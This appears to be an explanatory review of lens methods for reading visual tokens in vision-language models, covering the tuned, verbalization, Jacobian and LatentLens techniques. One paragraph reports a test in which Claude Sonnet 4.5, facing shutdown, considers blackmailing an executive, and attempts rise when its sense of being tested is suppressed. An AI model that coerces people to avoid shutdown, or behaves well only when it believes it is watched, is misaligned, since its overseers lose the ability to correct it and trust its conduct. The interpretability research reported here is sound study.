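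### Removing a direction shared by text

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, tried to remove the common words at their source. They collected vectors for the words of many captions, computed the average $m$, and found the directions $k_1, k_2, \dots$ along which the vectors varied most. The leading directions were nearly the same for different collections of text, so they seem to reflect language in general rather than particular subjects. The correction to a visual token $v$ is

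$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with a removed direction $k_i$ gives $v'\cdot k_i = m\cdot k_i$. Every visual token therefore has the same value along these directions as an average text token, so patches no longer differ along them.

A made-up example shows how this can reveal an object word. A visual token is (6, 2), where the first number is its component along the shared direction. The output vectors are (1, 0) for "a" and (0.2, 1) for "bench", so "a" scores 6 and "bench" scores 3.2. If the text average along the shared direction is 1, replacing the 6 with it changes the token to (1, 2). "Bench" then scores 2.2 and "a" scores 1.

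In layers 26 to 28 of a real model, the correction changed readouts from "a" to "doorway", from "by" to "refrigerator" and from a punctuation mark to "bench". Saini and colleagues show corrected readouts for eleven image patches from four photographs, and not all are recognisable words. They don't report how often the correction works across a larger sample, so these examples show only that it can work.

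Broader tests support the idea that the shared directions make visual tokens harder to read. A linear classifier identified 80 kinds of object more accurately from corrected visual tokens at every layer. Deleting directions can't add information, so the correction must have made existing information easier to use. It also reduced the share of captions containing an invented object, from 52.8% to 45.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 35.2% to 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA's captions mentioned slightly fewer of the objects actually in the image (75.1%, down from 77.9%), while Qwen's mentioned slightly more.

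Saini and colleagues conclude that training forces visual tokens too close to text and that language statistics then hide visual detail. The readouts alone don't establish that this happened, because a large component common to all visual tokens could favour "a" and "the" whatever its origin, and the same correction would suppress it.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct the logit lens by learning a separate translation for each layer. The tuned lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $A_\ell$, adds an offset $b_\ell$, and then applies the usual formula:

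$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

The offset stands in for the average of the updates that the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix allows for information that moves to different directions between layer $\ell$ and the end. Both start out changing nothing, and training adjusts them to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\Vert\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h)\big)$$

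where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own output at the same position. The language model stays frozen, and nobody has to label what a hidden state means. On text models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next word better than the logit lens and had much less bias towards particular words.

It has not helped on images. Krojer and colleagues trained it on about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 pictures, for four combinations of encoder and language model. The share of readouts that fitted the picture rose from 7.1% to 8.9% in one combination and fell in the other three. The largest fall was from 34.3% to 25.2%, with OLMo and CLIP. Early layers improved in that combination, but layers 24 to 31 lost between 31 and 44 percentage points.

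The likely explanation is the tuned lens's training target, which is the model's final output. Translating earlier layers towards that output is useful at text positions, where the model learned to make a prediction, but no training signal has shaped the output at image positions. If the final output at an image position is a comma, an accurate tuned lens will return a comma at the earlier layers too, even where the ordinary logit lens would have returned "plate". Other methods reach the vocabulary through attention heads or a linear approximation of the later layers, or train the model itself to give readable tokens, as in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

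## Correcting the projection before reading it

The tuned lens probably failed on images because training never shaped the model's output at image positions. But a vision-language model puts image content into words at text positions, when it writes a caption or an answer. Two methods from 2026 apply a matrix from the model's computation to a hidden state before applying the unembedding matrix $W_U$.

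### Attention heads that transcribe words

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. When a head attends to a hidden state, its matrix $W_V$ compresses the hidden state and its matrix $W_O$ turns the result into an update. The product $W_O W_V$ therefore determines what the head adds for a given hidden state.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, looked for the heads that let a model transcribe printed text. A photograph of a bird could call for "animal", "feathers" or "small", but the printed letters b-i-r-d have one right answer, which makes scoring easy. The researchers put random English words on 1,024 ImageNet photographs and asked the model to transcribe them. They scored head $k$ in layer $\ell$ by the average probability its output alone gave to the right word:

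$$s(\ell,k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathrm{LogitLens}\big(W_O^{(\ell,k)} z_x^{(\ell,k)}\big)_{w_x}$$

Here $z_x$ is the head's output before $W_O$, taken where the model is about to answer, and $w_x$ is the word in image $x$.

The high-scoring heads were mostly in late layers. In all four models tested, replacing the outputs of the top 10% with their averages destroyed the model's ability to transcribe. Doing the same to random late-layer heads did less damage.

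These heads also respond to things other than text. The two top heads in Qwen3-VL-2B attended to a subtitle when the model was asked to transcribe the text in an image, and to a mouse when it was asked which animal was in the same image. Feucht and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B a picture containing the printed word "bike" and forced the top heads to attend to a bird's wing instead. The model output "feathers", and when they redirected the heads to a branch, it output "branch".

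However, the model doesn't depend on these heads for every answer about an image. Disabling them in Qwen3-VL-2B had no effect on yes/no and numerical answers in VQAv2. Other answers got worse, but only slightly more than when the researchers disabled random heads.

### The verbalization lens

Redirecting attention takes a separate run of the model for every visual token. The verbalization lens approximates it with a single matrix, the sum of $W_O W_V$ over the set $\mathcal{O}$ of top-scoring heads:

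$$L = \sum_{(\ell,k)\in\mathcal{O}} W_O^{(\ell,k)} W_V^{(\ell,k)}, \qquad \mathrm{VerbalizationLens}(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(Lh)$$

For Qwen3-VL-8B, $\mathcal{O}$ contains 115 of the 1,152 heads. Unlike real redirection, the approximation applies late-layer heads to hidden states from any layer and projects their output onto the vocabulary without further processing. As with the plain logit lens, a visual token's unusual vector length has little effect.

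Feucht found by accident that this works on images, when the matrix gave the word "emoji" for an emoji pasted onto a photograph. Readable words appear from layer 0, before the language model has processed anything. For one outdoor photograph, the plain logit lens on Molmo2-7B at layer 0 gave fragments such as "inski" and "ibraltar". The verbalization lens gave "cloud", "grass", "concrete" and "pole", with some misses such as "fatt" and "meal". It also gave "pathway" where that word was printed in the picture. For the Qwen models, the output is often in Chinese.

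This supports the early matches that Wybitul and colleagues found by making pictures from words. The evidence is fairly direct because nobody fitted $L$ to labelled objects, so it can't have learned the link between a cloud and its name from such labels. But the developers of all four models trained the vision encoder along with the rest of the model, so the encoder may have learned to produce vectors that suit the language model. The result may not hold for a model like the first LLaVA, whose encoder stayed frozen.

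### Detecting and locating objects

To measure how well the lens detects objects, Feucht and colleagues compared COCO photographs that contained an object with random ones that didn't. They used only categories whose names are a single word piece, 56 of 80 in three of the models. An object's score was the highest probability of its name at any visual token in one layer. The verbalization lens's scores separated the two groups almost perfectly at every layer.

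The plain logit lens gave clearly different probabilities only in late layers. In the Qwen models, its scores in earlier layers still ranked many of the right photographs higher, but the probabilities were too small to notice in a readout. Summing all the heads instead of the top 10% also gave good rankings but low probabilities. So the choice of heads seems to matter most for bringing the right word to the top of the list.

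Locating the object was much harder. The researchers marked every token where the name's probability passed a threshold. The overlap (mIoU) in the table is the number of tokens in both the marked and the true region, divided by the number in either. Average precision (mAP) is calculated across all thresholds.

| Model and measure | Verbalization lens | Logit lens | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
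| Qwen3-VL-8B, overlap | 0.190 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, precision | 0.407 | 0.374 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, overlap | 0.249 | 0.223 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, precision | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.224 |

The true regions cover 15.7% of the tokens, so marking every token in the image would score about 0.157. Even 0.190 is therefore poor. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may store general information about the image at arbitrary positions, which would make an object's name appear on patches far from the object. Using one threshold for every object in every image may also lower the scores.

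In some cases, a Chinese word is more precise than an English one. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the English word "phone" scored highly on both a mobile phone and a landline. A Chinese word for mobile phones picked out only the mobile, and another used mostly for landlines only the landline.

Feucht and colleagues also compared their verbalization lens with LatentLens, which Krojer and colleagues use to match visual tokens to words in context. They gave GPT-5 a marked patch and five words from each method, and had it judge whether at least one word fitted. The verbalization lens scored 40.5 percentage points higher on average on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where LatentLens does badly in the early and middle layers. The two methods were about equal on the other three models. A word also counted as fitting if it described something elsewhere in the image, so a high score is compatible with the poor overlap in the table.

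### Replacing an ant with an iPod

If $L$ turns a hidden state into something close to a word's output vector, the inverse of $L$ should turn a word's output vector into a direction for hidden states. For a word piece $c$ with output vector $u_c$ in $W_U$, that direction would be $L^{-1}u_c$. In practice the full inverse doesn't work, because $L$ shrinks many directions almost to zero and the inverse magnifies them enormously.

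Suppose $L$ multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.01. The inverse sends the vector (1, 0.1) to (0.5, 10), so the coordinate that $L$ shrinks now dominates. A pseudo-inverse $L^+$ keeps only the strongest directions and sets the rest to zero, which gives (0.5, 0). Feucht and colleagues kept enough directions to account for 60% of the sum of squared strengths.

To replace one concept with another, they changed every visual token at every layer:

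$$h' = h - \lambda v_{\text{old}} + \alpha\lambda v_{\text{new}}, \qquad v_c = L^+u_c, \quad \lambda = \frac{h\cdot v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert v_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}$$

Where the old concept is absent, $\lambda$ is near zero and the edit does almost nothing. With "ant" replaced by "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod resting on a green plant stem, with a glossy, reddish-brown finish. After another edit, the 8B model called a hare a "Snowshoe cucumber". Given "revolver" as the new concept for a tractor, it described a surreal revolver modified to look like a classic car, apparently to account for the wheels, the number plate and the driver.

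In a test on 256 ImageNet photographs, a judge model rated how prominent each concept was in the caption and how well the rest of the caption was preserved. Directions from $L^+$ worked better than using $u_c$ directly, so the correction matters for editing as well as reading. The new concept had to be stronger than the old one had been. The published examples set $\alpha$ to 4 or 5, and setting it to 10 damaged the rest of the description.

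The edits show that these directions affect what the model writes, but it's less certain that they change how the model represents the object. The heads in $\mathcal{O}$ pass words from the image to the caption, so the edit may mainly change which noun they pass. The model could then invent the surreal car to reconcile "revolver" with the unedited wheels.

### The Jacobian lens

The verbalization lens uses a selected set of attention heads, while the Jacobian lens approximates everything the remaining layers do. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

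A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Its entry in row $a$ and column $b$ gives the change in output number $a$ per small change in input number $b$. Here the input is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and the output is the final hidden state at the same or a later position $t'$. The lens averages these matrices over positions and over 1,000 text passages:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h)$$

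The superscript $L$ is the last layer, as in earlier formulas, and not the verbalization matrix.

A small example shows what the correction does. Let the output vectors be (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for a comma, and suppose that a middle layer represents a dog as (0, 1). The logit lens returns the comma. If the later layers add twice the second coordinate to the first, then

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

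and "dog" wins by 2 to 1. Each word piece $w$ also gets a direction in the middle layer, $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$, which is (1, 2) for "dog". Moving a hidden state along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word now or later.

The averaging is meant to remove the effects of particular contexts. A hidden state for France may lead to "Paris" in one passage and to "wine" in another. Over many passages, these effects should average out and leave the general tendency to say "France". The tuned lens, by contrast, tends to skip ahead to the output. On a prompt that required the model to think of Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onward (on a scale where the last layer is 100). The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red".

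### What Anthropic found on text

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check that the model uses this intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of two directions, leaving the rest of the hidden state alone:

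$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad V = [v_{\text{spider}},\, v_{\text{ant}}], \quad c = V^+h$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two numbers in $c$. The answer changed to 6. On 50 such two-step prompts, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The model can also use one direction to answer several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about capital, language and continent. Only 40% of 192 such swaps succeeded, or 53% at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the number-word swaps did. The model may represent numbers in directions that don't match the vectors for single number words.

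The researchers also compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt where they knew the unspoken intermediate step. The Jacobian lens recovered it most reliably in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small in two. An independent article, *J-Space* (2026), shows a similar pattern on the open model Gemma 3 4B. On a version of the spider prompt, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 with the Jacobian lens, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

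The lens can reveal things a model doesn't mention. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an AI assistant that learns from company emails that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for words about tests and fiction cut the share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

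The model can use information that doesn't appear in the readout. When it continued a text with fixed line lengths, it broke lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout until a question asked for the length. A word that does appear may also be irrelevant to the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which famous author the model named for a Spanish passage, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

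Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of a hidden state made up of a few such word directions, and compare it to a theory of conscious access in the human brain. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes the lens, a technique, from the J-space, which it treats as a hoped-for approximation of the model's actual workspace. The finding more relevant to reading visual tokens is that these directions account for less than 10% of the variation in hidden states, so the readout leaves out most of what a hidden state contains.

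### Using the Jacobian lens on images

The paper reports no experiments on photographs. Its appendix describes one prompt as an ASCII face, a drawing made of typed characters, which entered the model as text. The paper says the lens shows the model recognising this face, which it calls an image, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists "recognition of an image" among the results.

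Others have since applied the lens to visual tokens. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* uses it on the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. In a picture of a dog on grass, the dog's patches read as "dog" from layer 12 onward, and the grass patches as "grass". With the logit lens, "dog" began to rank first only in the middle layers. The comparison suggests that the encoder and connector already supply the concept and the language model translates it into its own vocabulary. But this is one image, and twelve layers of the language model had already processed the patches. Another post, *Reading into VLM hallucinations using the Jacobian lens*, applies the method to LLaVA-1.5-7B.

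A prompt with an image complicates the averaging. If 576 visual tokens share a prompt with 24 text tokens, 96% of a plain average over source positions comes from the image. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) therefore averages within three groups first (image, text and the formatting tokens of the prompt) and gives each group equal weight:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\left[\frac{1}{3}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{t\in g}\;\sum_{\substack{t'\ge t\\ t'\in\text{text}}}\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}}\right]$$

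Here $g$ runs over the three groups. The second change is to count only text positions as outputs, so the final hidden states at image positions no longer enter the calculation. This avoids the problem that affected the tuned lens. A companion version computes the slopes back through the connector into the vision encoder, so it can give words for vectors that have never entered the language model.

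De Senneville and colleagues also use Jacobians to compute their linear approximation for asking about an object's colour. They compute a separate matrix for each fixed question, so the result depends on the question. They found the slopes noisy, because the model's response can resemble a smooth step. On the flat part of a step, the slope is near zero even if a large change would reverse the answer. The Jacobian lens has the same weakness in principle, though averaging over many texts reduces the noise.

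### What the two lenses assume and cost

The verbalization matrix is related to $J_\ell$. If a text position attends to a visual token with weight $a$, one head's direct contribution to the Jacobian is roughly $a\,W_O W_V$, ignoring normalisation and any change in the attention weights. $J_\ell$ averages such contributions from all heads and adds the indirect contributions through later layers. The verbalization matrix keeps only the direct contributions of the selected heads and sets $a$ to 1 for each.

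The verbalization lens therefore returns words that those heads would pass on if they attended to the token. The Jacobian lens returns words that the hidden state would tend to make the model output, averaged over contexts. The model may not use either kind of information when it answers a question about a particular picture.

The verbalization lens assumes that heads chosen for reading printed words are suitable for objects, and that one matrix can serve every layer. Its results at layer 0 suggest that both assumptions hold reasonably well in the four models. The Jacobian lens needs no choice of heads and has a separate matrix for each layer, but it assumes that average slopes describe the effect of a particular hidden state. Using it on visual tokens also assumes that a matrix computed from text works for them. In Anthropic's models, its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the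 layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack content the model could put into words or the lens fails to show it. Feucht and colleagues didn't include the Jacobian lens in their comparisons, so it is unclear which of the two lenses works better on early visual tokens.

Scoring the heads takes one forward pass for each of 1,024 images, after which $L$ is a sum of existing weights. The Jacobian lens takes one backward pass per text for each number in the hidden state. For a model with 4,096 numbers and 1,000 texts, that makes about 4 million passes, although they can run in batches and each covers all layers. Ten texts were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, which would reduce the total to about 41,000 passes. Once the matrix is computed, each method adds one matrix multiplication per readout.

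### One word piece at a time

Both corrections end at $W_U$, so they can return only individual word pieces. In the blackmail scenario, the Jacobian lens returned "black", and the researchers could complete the word because they had read the emails. In most of its models, the verbalization lens could not score 24 of the 80 COCO categories because the category names take several pieces. Its edits have the same restriction.

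A list of words also doesn't show which words belong together. If a patch covers the edge of a red cup on a blue plate, the readout could be "red", "blue", "cup" and "plate", but the list would be the same for a blue cup on a red plate. Even a single word can be ambiguous, since "orange" may refer to the fruit or the colour.

Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. The template lens covers about 12,700 words, including long ones. For each word, Claude writes passages that break off just before the word would appear, and the researchers average the model's hidden states at that point. They then subtract the average for the other words and correct for directions in which the hidden states vary a lot anyway, which gives a direction for the whole word. The template lens recovered intermediate steps of one to four word pieces about equally well, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as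 the words got longer. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

The oracle lens returns short phrases, such as "blackmail him by revealing" in the email scenario. It requires training two additional models. Its phrases account for 31% of the variation in hidden states after a rescaling that evens out the directions. The researchers tested both extensions only on text. Applying the template lens to images would raise a new difficulty, because its directions come from positions where the model is about to say a word, and visual tokens never occupy such positions.

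## Matching image tokens to words in context

Researchers can store the hidden states of words in actual sentences, known as contextual embeddings, and search these instead of the vocabulary for the closest match to a visual token. LatentLens, built by Krojer and colleagues, uses this method. It needs no training and returns phrases instead of isolated word pieces.

### How LatentLens works

In the first stage, Krojer and colleagues built an index by running each language model on 2.99 million short captions from Visual Genome, in which people described individual regions of photographs. For word piece $t$ of caption $j$, they stored the hidden state $r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}$ at eight layers: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end. To save memory, they kept at most 20 contexts per word piece at each layer.

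The second stage compares a visual token from layer $m$ with everything in the index:

$$s_{j,t}^{(\ell)} = \cos\big(h_i^{(m)},\, r_{j,t}^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The readout is the highest-scoring captions, usually five, with the matching word marked in each. The search covers all stored layers at once, so a visual token from layer 2 can match a word from layer 16. The embedding readout uses the same search, but with one fixed vector for each word piece.

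One of the captions is "stone tower with gold clocks". When the model processes "clocks", attention brings in information from "stone", "tower" and "gold", so the stored vector differs from the one for "clocks" in a caption about a bedside table. Suppose a researcher takes the visual token for a patch near the clock face in a photograph of a clock tower. If its cosine similarity is highest with "clocks" from the first caption, LatentLens returns that caption, and the reader learns what kind of clock the patch resembles. On one patch from a church tower, the logit lens gave some fitting words at a late layer, while LatentLens gave phrases such as "large tower with clocks" at all layers.

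The surrounding phrase can also clarify what a word means. For example, a patch showing a building matched "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. Without the caption, a reader might think "stories" meant tales. When the match is only part of a word, such as "elf" in "belfry", the caption shows the whole word.

However, because of the causal mask, the stored vector depends only on the matched word and the words before it. One visual token matched "bald" in "the blue shirt the bald man has on". The model computed that vector from "the blue shirt the bald", so "man has on" did not affect the match.

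Building an index took about 13 hours for each language model and produced 26 gigabytes of vectors. A search then takes about 29 milliseconds per image.

### How often the words fit

Krojer and colleagues built nine models by pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B) with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the connector between the two. They also tested six already trained models from other developers, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

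The judge, GPT-5, received the photograph with a red box around the visual token and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the box, and five words from one of the methods. It could label a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to what the box shows) or global (visible elsewhere in the photograph). A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words received any of these labels.

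To check the judge, the researchers annotated 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement $p_e$ that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = 0.68$$

With $p_o = 0.844$, chance agreement comes to about 51%, so the judge closed roughly two-thirds of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

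| Method | Average over 15 models | Range in the nine trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding readout | 32% | 34–62% with OLMo, 20–50% with LLaMA3, under 20% with Qwen2 |
| Logit lens | 24% | Under 25% in early layers, 60–80% in late layers with OLMo |
| LatentLens | 68% | 60–85% at nearly every layer |

Each rate for one model at one layer is based on 100 patches, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points. LatentLens's lead is much larger than that, but small differences between layers may be due to chance.

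Uninformative readouts can also earn a fairly high score. Krojer and colleagues trained one connector only to help the model answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture. The model scored about 38%, although the words that passed were a few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". An ordinary connector scored 12% after 100 of its 12,000 training steps. So 68% is a clear success, but it doesn't mean that two-thirds of visual tokens have specific descriptions. The spatial result also suggests that visual tokens come to resemble fitting words because the connector learned from captions.

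A stricter criterion gives much lower rates. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied the embedding readout to visual tokens inside an object's bounding box and counted a token as a match only if the object's annotated label was among the top five words. About 2% of these tokens passed at the input and around 10% after layer 7. Some of the tokens that failed may have yielded a colour, a material or a more specific name, all of which GPT-5 could accept.

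### An encoder that never saw text

DINOv2's visual tokens were about as readable as those from encoders trained with text. With LLaMA3, LatentLens found fitting words for 77.4% of DINOv2's visual tokens and 62.3% of SigLIP's, while the logit lens found them for about 7% of each encoder's tokens. Since the encoder and the language model stayed frozen, the connector must have learned the link between DINOv2's vectors and words.

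A GPT-4o judge nevertheless gave the captions from the DINOv2 models only 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for the other two encoders. One reason may be a loss of detail. For patches showing printed text, OLMo with CLIP gave the printed words, while DINOv2 led to generic words such as "screenshot". "Screenshot" may well fit the picture, so a token can count as interpretable even if it lacks the detail a caption needs.

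The exact words also depend partly on chance. When Krojer and colleagues retrained the connector for OLMo and CLIP from a different random start, the share of interpretable tokens hardly changed, but on average only 2.5 of the five nearest word pieces stayed the same, though the new ones were similar in meaning. The meaning the five neighbours share is therefore more reliable than any one of them. Replacing the three-layer connector with a single matrix also left the share of interpretable tokens almost unchanged.

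### Early visual tokens match middle-layer text

Because the index covers several layers, it also shows which layer of the language model best matches a visual token. With OLMo and SigLIP, most neighbours of visual tokens at layer 0 came from layer 8. From about layer 8 onward, visual tokens matched text from their own layer. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest text came from layer 16 regardless of the visual token's layer. In all six finished models, visual tokens at the input similarly matched text from a later layer, though in Qwen2-VL-7B this was only layer 4.

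Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. They stored nothing between layers 8 and 16, so the best match could be at a layer they didn't test.

Their explanation is that visual tokens already carry context from the encoder, while text tokens gain it only inside the language model. In the nine trained models, the cosine similarity between text tokens and their input vectors often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. For visual tokens, it often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers. The great length of the visual token vectors may account for some of this stability. In Qwen2-VL-7B, where the language model also learned from images, visual tokens changed far more, and their similarity to the input eventually fell to 0.10.

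Fan and colleagues provide separate evidence that visual tokens don't need the first few layers. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which visual tokens entered the model at a later layer. The table gives average scores over several groups of tests, with scores for locating an object from a description listed separately.

| Where visual tokens enter | All tests | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|
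| Input (original model) | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| Layer 4 | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| Layer 5 | 53.3 | 56.8 |
| Layer 6 | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| Layer 8 | 51.9 | 52.7 |
| Layer 10 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

Inserting visual tokens at layers 4 to 6 did no harm and slightly improved the average score. But these models could adapt to the new entry point during training, so the scores don't show that an ordinary connector's output already has the form of middle-layer text. In another test, Fan and colleagues scaled the visual token vectors down to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed them about as actively as text, and the model understood images less well. This may be because early processing suits words better than images, but the model had also never seen such short visual vectors in training.

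For a readout by comparison, the result suggests including text vectors from around layers 8 to 16, even when the visual token comes from the input. For patching, it suggests copying an early visual token into a middle layer of the target prompt, after adjusting the vector's length. The patching suggestion is a prediction, because a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that the remaining layers can put the copied vector into words, and a later target layer leaves fewer layers to do so.

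### Neighbours of nearly everything

LatentLens's results varied more across off-the-shelf models than across the nine models trained for the study. The average over layers was 86% for Molmo-7B-D and 78% for Molmo-72B, but 55–62% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Size alone can't explain the differences, since the largest model, Molmo-72B, had the second-highest average.

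In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the largest drops to hubs, a few contextual embeddings that become the nearest neighbour of most visual tokens whatever the picture shows. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (2025) finds that when a language model predicts text, hubs are common words suited to the context and often the right prediction. But when the aim is to find what a patch shows, hubs are errors because they don't depend on the picture.

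Feucht and colleagues had a similar problem when they rebuilt LatentLens for their comparison with the verbalization lens. In the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, some of the nearest neighbours were blank spaces, so the researchers retrieved 32 neighbours and kept the first five that weren't blank. This filter removes blanks, but a hub that is an ordinary word would stay on the list.

The November correction changes the vectors before the search. For each dimension $d$, it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation:

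$$\tilde h_d = \frac{h_d - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

Visual tokens and text vectors are standardized separately, each using its own means and standard deviations, computed on inputs kept out of the test. Subtracting the mean is the centring described earlier. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents dimensions with large values from dominating the cosine.

A made-up example shows the effect of the division. Suppose that after centring, a cat patch is (20, 2), the text vector for "cat" is (−5, 2) and a hub is (100, 0). In both modalities, the standard deviation is 50 in the first dimension and 1 in the second.

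| Cat patch compared with | "cat" | hub |
|---|---|---|
| After centring only | −0.89 | 0.995 |
| After dividing as well | 0.97 | 0.20 |

Before the division, the large first dimension determines the result, and the patch matches the hub. Afterwards, the patch is (0.4, 2), "cat" is (−0.1, 2) and the hub is (2, 0), so the second dimension counts and the patch matches "cat".

Krojer and colleagues applied the correction to the three models with the largest drops: Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The share of interpretable tokens then stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers, with the same images and judge. The update doesn't show how much of the gain comes from centring and how much from the division.

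The 68% average was measured before the correction and would now be higher. The verbalization lens's large lead on LLaVA-NeXT-34B was also measured before the correction, in September, so much of that lead may have come from hubs.

Hubs could also distort the layer comparison. If one vector from layer 16 is a close match for visual tokens from every layer, layer 16 will look like the best match for all of them, which is the pattern in Qwen2 with SigLIP. But LatentLens found a fitting word for 74.3% of that model's visual tokens, so irrelevant hubs can't have filled all of the top five matches for most of them. Repeating the layer comparison with vectors corrected for hubs would be a better test.

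Some visual tokens may have no content to describe. Fan and colleagues found that about 40% of the visual tokens entering LLaVA-1.5 carry almost no information specific to the image. Removing the largest such group, about 30% of all visual tokens, raised the model's average score from 52.7 to 53.7. LatentLens still returns five neighbours for these tokens, because a nearest-neighbour search always returns results.

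The similarity score might help identify them. In LLaMA3 and Qwen2 with CLIP, the best cosine similarities at layer 16 form two clusters, one around 0.15–0.2 and the other around 0.35–0.4. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the lower cluster could be background. If so, a user could discard readouts that score below a threshold, which would have to differ between models.

### What the captions allow

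LatentLens can only return phrases from its corpus, Visual Genome, which mostly describes everyday objects. An X-ray or a circuit diagram would therefore get the closest everyday phrase. Nouns make up 45–50% of the matches, which may partly reflect how people write captions.

The number of stored vectors matters less than one might expect. Krojer and colleagues averaged the results for three models at four layers:

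| Share of the index used | Interpretable tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

An index of about 250 megabytes is therefore enough to find a fitting word nearly as often. But the judge didn't see the phrases, which probably become less precise with fewer contexts.

To see whether better phrases existed, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the best matches for 20 visual tokens over six rounds, keeping the versions with the highest cosine similarity. Similarity rose for 17 of the 20, and the average gain across all 20 was 0.017. In one case, changing a phrase about a black and white building with a peaked roof to "grand arched beige building" raised the similarity from 0.415 to 0.463. The top-matching word changed for seven tokens, so the corpus can affect which word a user sees first. The judge had already found all 20 tokens interpretable, and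 the test measured similarity to the vector rather than accuracy about the picture.

The software that Krojer and colleagues released uses a broader corpus by default, with 117,000 sentences written by a language model and covering about 23,000 concepts. Users can also supply their own corpus, such as radiology reports for medical images. The published evaluation used the Visual Genome captions, so its percentages may not apply to the default corpus or to a user's own.

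### What the judge didn't test

Although LatentLens returns phrases, GPT-5 was given only the matching words to judge, because full sentences led it to report associations that weren't there. Judging single words also made the comparison with the other two lenses fair, but it left LatentLens's main advantage largely untested.

Krojer and colleagues examined the phrases separately by labelling 50 cases in which GPT-5 had accepted the top match. The words before the match improved the description in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and were misleading or irrelevant in 8%. These figures do not cover cases where the word itself was wrong. A phrase can also include details that no single patch could show. For example, one visual token matched "behind" in a caption about two friends in matching aprons with a large blue car parked behind them. Most of that caption probably does not describe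 the patch.

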